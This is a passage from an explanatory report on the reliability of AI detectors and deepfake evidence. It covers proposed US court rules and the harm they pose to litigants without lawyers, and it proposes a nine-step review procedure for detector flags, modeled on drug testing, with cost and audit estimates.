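It is unclear whether a detector score would satisfy the first step. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, has proposed a list of facts that might, including inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody. The list doesn't include detector scores. If a judge accepted any flag, a challenger could run a genuine picture through one detector after another until one flagged it, forcing the other side into the second step.

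Supporters of the rule doubt that judges and jurors can tell real recordings from synthetic ones. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) presents a paper arguing that the present rules rest on the unstated assumption that they can. At the committee's October meeting in Boston, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not expect science ever to provide a way to detect AI images. Her work there includes provenance records, the main alternative to detection. Other panelists had no such connection, but Brinsa does not report whether they agreed with her.

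Opponents point out that courts have seen few such disputes. In a January 2026 survey of federal judges, 15 of 931 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports the same figure. Most of the 15 had seen one such challenge. The survey couldn't count fakes that nobody questioned, as in the Texas case, and left out state courts, which hear most family disputes.

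Judges can already stop lawyers from raising baseless doubts, as *Lee* shows. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let the defense demonstrate how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

By November 2026 neither rule had moved forward. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project amid worries about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI.

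### People without lawyers

Most of the 13 Pennsylvania cases in Charlotin's tally involved people representing themselves. One of them, who had sued for sex discrimination, had to pay a $1,000 fine and lost the case. Looking up a citation takes little effort, so a judge can reasonably expect it even from someone without a lawyer. Disputing a detector score could require an expert. Federal courts can pay for an expert if a criminal defendant can't afford one, but people in civil suits have no comparable right. Commenters on Rule 707 warned of an "uneven playing field" between rich and poor litigants.

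The deepfake rule could also help or hurt someone with little money. Suppose a tenant offers a phone video of a flooded apartment. Under the first step, the landlord couldn't make her pay to prove it genuine just by calling it fake. But if she had saved the video from a messaging app, she might have no original file and little metadata, and both would count against her under Capra's list. Once the landlord met the first step, the draft's note says her own testimony would ordinarily not be enough to prove the video was real. A company with archived security footage would have much less trouble proving its video genuine.

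Asylum applicants in the United States are in an even weaker position. The government doesn't pay for their lawyers. Immigration judges aren't bound by the federal evidence rules, so they don't have to apply *Daubert* to a detector score. They ask whether evidence is relevant and its use fair. An application normally includes a personal statement in English, though the applicant often told the story in another language. If a volunteer used AI to translate it, a detector might correctly flag the English wording, but the flag would not be evidence of whether the persecution happened. It could still make the judge doubt the applicant, and applicants whom judges don't believe usually lose.

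Immigration courts have faced a similar problem when two applicants' statements match closely, which can happen because one copied the other or because the same person prepared both. In *Matter of R-K-K-* (2015), the Board of Immigration Appeals required judges to tell the applicant which similarities troubled them, allow a reasonable chance to explain, and then weigh all the circumstances. Judges could do the same with an AI flag, although a detector score, unlike a matching passage, gives the applicant nothing specific to answer.

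## What steps should come between a flag and a penalty?

American immigration judges must follow set steps before they hold a suspiciously similar statement against an applicant. Most of the other safeguards that a person flagged by an AI detector would need also exist, in drug testing, university rules or ombudsman decisions. Put in order, they form a nine-step procedure that a university, publisher or employer could follow.

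### Before anyone runs a detector

The institution first needs a written rule on which uses of AI it allows. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, considers this essential. According to the OIA's *Casework note* on AI complaints, a university-wide policy is often too general, and individual courses may need their own guidance. "No AI" doesn't make clear whether students can use grammar checkers, translation or search engines, so the rule should name each kind of help and state whether it is allowed, allowed if disclosed, or banned. A high detector score may reflect use that the student had disclosed, as an article on the University of Technology Sydney's website points out.

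The rule should also include a date. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), an article on Australian Catholic University, reports that Leah Kaufmann, an academic there and a union officer, complained that universities' AI policies either did not exist or changed every semester.

The second step is to fix the cutoff in advance, so that nobody can look at a score of 62% and then decide that 60% is enough. Isley and colleagues offer a way to choose one. They tested six combinations of detector and label on admissions essays written before ChatGPT, and in their main analysis relied only on the two that wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of applicants on average. They counted applicants instead of essays, which also suits accusations, because the penalty falls on a person.

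### A custody record for text

The third step is to keep a record of the test. In drug testing, the custody form shows that the laboratory tested the sample the driver gave. An essay needs a similar record, even though there is usually no doubt about whose file it is, because a detector scores the text that software extracts from the file, and that text can include things the writer never wrote.

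In the admissions study, stripping out headers and printed questions changed 2.7% of the labels, mostly from AI to not AI. Cleaning a file can also introduce errors. The researchers had a language model clean the files, compared the versions character by character, then read about 1,200 cases themselves and undid the model's changes in a few. An office that cleans a file should keep both versions. If a flag disappears once the assignment question is removed, it is no longer a good reason to question the student, though this doesn't prove the student wrote the essay.

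A useful record would contain:

- the file as the person submitted it, and the exact text that the detector received
- the detector's name, version and settings, including the cutoff
- the date, and who ran the scan
- the full report, with the result for each passage
- every other scan of the same work, including those that found nothing
- the AI rule in force when the person handed in the work

Listing every scan prevents an accuser from trying five detectors and reporting only one. Each scan's date matters because detectors have bugs. According to the release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, from December 6 to 15, 2023, the software scored documents under 300 words that it should have refused. A student accused over a short answer during that period could use the date to challenge the score. Earlier that year, Turnitin fixed a formatting fault that affected the percentage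 and another fault that highlighted bibliography entries.

Detectors also change without any visible sign to the user. Turnitin updated its model in October 2025 and February 2026 and announced this in its notes, but the reports looked the same. Old reports keep their scores, while the new model scores resubmitted work. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warns staff that a draft and a final version may score differently if an update came between them.

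A student who asks for a rerun may get a different test, because the vendor may have updated the detector since the flag. In drug testing, by contrast, the urine changes in storage while the chemistry stays much the same. A reviewer should ask whether the vendor can still run the version that produced the flag. If it can't, and the current version clears the text, the flag loses most of its value as evidence. If the current version also flags the text, that adds little, because two versions from one company are likely to share mistakes.

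The record should also show who has received the work. The University of Divinity's *Academic Integrity Procedure* (2025) requires that teaching staff's unauthorized uploads of student work to detectors be reported to a dean, the university secretary or both. Pasting an essay into a free detector website gives it to an outside company and usually leaves the university with no record beyond a screenshot.

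### While the flag is under review

The fourth step is to hold off any penalty until the review ends. A transport employer that wants to remove a driver before the physician has finished reviewing a positive test must apply for permission. The US Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.21* requires the application to include two years of figures on how many laboratory positives physicians upheld. A university that wants to withhold grades during an investigation could similarly have to publish how many of its flags were upheld on review.

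The University of Divinity requires staff to investigate and classify the conduct before anyone decides on an outcome. Madeleine, the Australian nursing student, believes she missed out on a graduate job partly because her university withheld her results while it investigated. A provisional grade would have protected her, and her university could still have changed it later. Degrees and printed books are harder to take back, so a short delay to a graduation or publication is reasonable if it has a deadline.

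The fifth step is to confirm the flag with a different kind of evidence, such as an invented source or a failed interview. Chatham University's *Detecting AI Writing Is Difficult* recommends that instructors check citations, request drafts and meet the student before they refer a case. It also lists generic transitions and oddly balanced paragraphs as clues, but these are mostly features a detector has already measured.

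Institutions may not follow their own rules on confirmation. Tania Broadley of Australian Catholic University told Bergin that the university immediately dismissed any case that rested only on Turnitin's detector. But emails and documents that ABC News obtained indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

The confirmation step must also be able to clear the person accused. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes a postgraduate whose flagged essay contained references that appeared to be invented. The student said they had recorded the references wrongly, and produced the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university still upheld the allegation and failed the student on the module. Before asking for drafts, staff should decide what kind would end the case. They could then charge the student separately over the faulty references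 if those broke a rule.

### The reviewer

The sixth step is an independent review, modeled on the medical review officer's role in drug testing. The reviewer should not have taught the accused person, raised the flag or worked for a detector company. Australian Catholic University's *Student Academic Misconduct Procedures* bar anyone who took part in the referral or investigation from sitting on the committee that decides the case. A publisher could use a standards editor from outside the department that commissioned the work.

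The reviewer should mainly ask what help the person had, such as a grammar checker, a translator, a tutor, dictation software or an editor who rewrote a paragraph, and whether the rule allowed it. If permitted help explains the flag, the reviewer should report only that there is no finding, just as a physician reviewing a drug test reports the result as negative when a valid prescription explains it. A dyslexic student who used approved writing software would then not have to reveal the disability to the instructor.

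Students' answers about what help they used are easy to misread. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* describes a second-language student at an English university who mentioned to a misconduct panel that they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel recorded this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator partly upheld the student's complaint and found that the university had never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native writers.

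Several rules for physicians who review drug tests, in eCFR's *§ 40.121 Who is qualified to act as an MRO?* and the sections after it, would also suit reviews of AI-detector flags. The physician must speak to the driver personally, and assistants may schedule the call but not collect explanations. Before asking about medicines, the physician must warn the driver that some answers may go to other people. Employers may not retaliate against a physician who reports a testing problem to the regulator. A university reviewer who keeps clearing students would need the same protection, particularly from colleagues who keep referring students.

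### Disclosure, appeal and correction

The seventh step is to show the accused the evidence. The OIA expects a university to tell the student in writing what they may have done and why it thinks so, and to send all the evidence, including the detector's report, in time for them to prepare. The law firm Steptoe advises universities to let students challenge the detector's reliability at the hearing, which is hard to do without knowing which version of the detector produced the score.

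The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes a university that called an international student to an oral examination after a Turnitin flag, without sharing any of its evidence beforehand. The examiners tested the student's knowledge but did not ask how the student had done the work. The student received a zero and appealed, explaining that months-old work was hard to recall and that they had thought Grammarly was allowed. The university replied that the appeal did not meet the required grounds. The OIA upheld the student's complaint and recommended that the university offer to consider the case afresh.

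The eighth step is an appeal to someone new, who can rerun the scan and question the reviewer's judgment. Drug testing is a poor model for this appeal. A second laboratory can retest the urine, but only the physician may change a verified result, and an arbitrator can't overturn the physician's medical judgment. Those limits may be acceptable when a laboratory has identified the drug. In an AI case, the reviewer's judgment is the least tested part of the procedure, so the person hearing the appeal must be able to reverse it.

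The ninth step is to correct the record after a wrong finding. A physician who changes a drug result must immediately tell the employer in writing. Truck drivers' violations also go into a federal database. According to FMCSA's *Clearinghouse Submit Data Review Petition*, the agency decides requests for correction within 45 days, or 14 if the error is keeping the driver from work. Drivers can't use these requests to challenge the accuracy of a test. A procedure for AI-detector findings should adopt the same deadlines but let people challenge the accuracy of the result.

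The institution should send the correction to everyone who received the accusation, including scholarship offices and other publishers. It should also remove cleared flags from the person's file, or a later reviewer may treat a second false flag as a repeat offense. It can keep anonymous counts for audits.

| Step | Drug-testing step it copies | Who already does it, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
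| 1. Written rule on AI | Federal list of drugs | Master's program in the admissions study |
| 2. Cutoff fixed in advance | Federal cutoffs | Isley and colleagues, for research |
| 3. Record of file and scan | Custody form | Chatham University, which asks staff to note what they reviewed |
| 4. No penalty during review | Ban on early removal | University of Divinity |
| 5. Different kind of evidence | Mass spectrometry | Chatham University |
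| 6. Independent reviewer | Medical review officer | Australian Catholic University |
| 7. Disclosure | Physician names the drug found | Universities that follow the OIA's guidance |
| 8. Appeal to someone new | Second laboratory | OIA, once internal appeals end |
| 9. Correction | Physician changes the result | Adelphi University, by court order |

### What review costs

Suppose 10,000 students each hand in one piece of work and 1,000 of them break the rule. The detector flags 800 of the rule-breakers and 90 of the 9,000 honest students. A careful reviewer spends two hours on each flag, clears 90% of the flagged honest students and wrongly clears 20% of the flagged rule-breakers. The review takes 1,780 hours, about 45 weeks of full-time work for one person. After it, 9 honest students and 640 rule-breakers face a penalty.

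Nobody has measured how often reviewers clear either group, so the 90% and 20% are assumptions. The table shows what happens when the review is worse.

| Review of the 890 flags | Hours | Honest students punished | Rule-breakers punished | Share of findings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90 | 800 | 10.1% |
| Careful: two hours each, clears 90% of honest students and 20% of rule-breakers | 1,780 | 9 | 640 | 1.4% |
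| Perfunctory: 15 minutes each, clears 10% and 2% | 223 | 81 | 784 | 9.4% |
| Long but uninformative: two hours each, clears 20% of both | 1,780 | 72 | 640 | 10.1% |

The perfunctory review takes more time than the careful one for each honest student it clears, about 25 hours compared with 22. It also leaves 81 honest students worse off than a flag alone would, because their files now show that a reviewer agreed with the detector. In the last row, the reviewer spends two hours per case but can't tell honest students from those who used AI, so the share of wrong findings is the same as with no review.

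Even careful review works less well when few people break the rule. If only 100 of the 10,000 students do, the detector flags 80 of them and 99 honest students. The same reviewer finishes in 358 hours, but about 10 of the 74 students still suspected after review are honest. A severe penalty would then need another piece of independent evidence.

### Matching the steps to the harm

The procedure should be more thorough when a mistake would do more harm. An instructor who only wants to ask a student about an essay, for example, doesn't need a hearing.

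| Possible consequence | What should come first |
|---|---|
| Private conversation | Written rule, fixed cutoff, and a copy of the report for the student |
| Redoing the work, or a lower mark on it | Also the full record, confirming evidence, a chance to reply and a simple appeal |
| Failing a course, suspension, expulsion, or loss of a job or book contract | All nine steps |
| Public accusation | All nine steps, and time to answer before publication |

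For minor or first cases, the OIA considers it good practice to teach the student what is allowed. When a university imposes a penalty, the OIA expects it to explain why a lighter one would not be enough.

A public accusation should rank with the most serious penalties, even if no formal penalty follows, because a later correction won't reach everyone who saw it. No one can make strangers on social media follow the nine steps, but an editor who receives a screenshot from one can treat it as a tip, scan the original manuscript and record the result, and speak to the writer before saying anything in public.

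### Audits and the makers' duties

An institution can check a detector by running it on text that people certainly wrote, such as coursework from before November 2022. If the detector flags none of 300 old essays, its false-positive rate on that kind of work is probably below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 essays with no flags. The institution should publish the results by subject and length, and count "mixed" labels separately.

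An audit goes out of date when the detector changes. Turnitin updated its model in October 2025 and again in February 2026, so a university that tested it in September 2025 would need to repeat the audit after each update, using texts that Turnitin has not kept for training.

The reviewers need auditing too. A university could pay volunteers to write essays under observation, mix those essays in with the real cases, and have the volunteers sit the interviews. The share of volunteers the reviewers clear would give a measured figure to replace the 90% assumed in the cost example. Including volunteers who had a chatbot write their essays would give a measured figure to replace the assumed 20%.

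Much of this work should fall on the companies that sell detectors. Turnitin promises a "low false positive rate" in its notes on its October 2025 and February 2026 updates but gives no figure. It would be reasonable to require detector makers to publish error rates for each version, announce updates before they take effect, and keep old versions running until the deadline for appeals has passed. Drug-testing laboratories must admit inspectors from the US Department of Transportation and from the employers that use their services, with or without notice. An equivalent rule would let a university or an outside researcher test a detector on texts the vendor didn't choose.

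Detector makers should also have to tell customers about faults that may have affected past results. Turnitin's published bug reports partly do this, and are better than Microgenics' silence about its faulty drug tests. But a general notice doesn't reach a student whom an instructor has already accused. In New York, *Landon v. Kroll* established that a drug laboratory owes a duty of care to the person tested. It is unclear whether courts would extend that duty to a detector company, which could argue that it had warned customers not to rely on the score alone.

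### The objection that review is too slow

At the error rates in the cost example, an instructor with 300 essays for a single assignment would get about 27 flags, which would take 53 hours to review. No instructor can do that unpaid. Tulane University's *Why AI Detection Cannot Be the Foundation of Academic Integrity* cites an example from Jisc, a British education technology body, of an institution that handles 480,000 assessments a year. If all the work were honest, a 1% error rate would produce about 4,800 wrong flags. At two hours each, reviewing them would take 9,600 hours, or more than five people working full-time for a year.

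Delay also hurts the accused. Australian Catholic University told one student that ten weeks was "well within the timeframe allowed" for issuing an infringement, and blamed the delay on the number of referrals and a shortage of staff. Students interviewed that long after handing in an essay will remember less of it, and the OIA expects examiners to allow for this.

An institution that lacks the resources to check its flags can produce fewer by raising the cutoff or scanning only the assignments in which AI is banned. It can also let a flag lapse if nobody has decided the case within, say, four weeks. The drug-testing system moves quickly partly because it has time limits, such as the 72 hours a driver has to call the physician.

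People can still act on suspicion when there is no formal procedure. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied did not use detectors and had no systematic way of judging violations. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay still lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points. The researchers adjusted for about 400 other features of the application, but unmeasured differences could explain part of the gap. Because the officers recognized AI writing only imperfectly, some applicants who wrote their own essays were probably penalized too, without being accused and so without a chance to respond.

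### Spending the money on supervised or oral assessment

The 1,780 hours in the cost example would also be enough for a conversation of almost 11 minutes with each of the 10,000 students. Tulane University suggests short interviews about submitted work, with questions such as why the student chose one source over another and where the hardest thinking happened. These interviews would include the 200 rule-breakers the detector missed, and the university wouldn't have to accuse anyone first. A student who couldn't explain the work would get a low mark for understanding, which an examiner can justify without proving who wrote the work.

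This objection is strongest where AI use is common, because review takes more time as the number of flags rises. If only 100 students broke the rule, the 358 hours of review would allow about two minutes per student, too little to be useful. The comparison also leaves out the time examiners need to read the work and schedule the interviews. Tulane acknowledges that a professor who can easily examine five graduate students will struggle with 80 undergraduates.

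Universities can use different approaches for different assessments. Under the University of Sydney's "two-lane" system, some assessments allow AI, so a detector flag on one of those would not point to a violation. Steptoe also suggests handwritten exams, oral exams and assignments that students hand in as a series of drafts. Moving the most important marks to assessments like these would leave far fewer flags to review.

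Supervised exams can't replace some kinds of work. A dissertation takes years, and many online students never visit a campus. Exams also disadvantage some of the students whom detectors may misjudge, including those who write slowly in a second language. Newspapers, publishers and courts can't set exams, so a writer they accuse still needs someone to check the flag.
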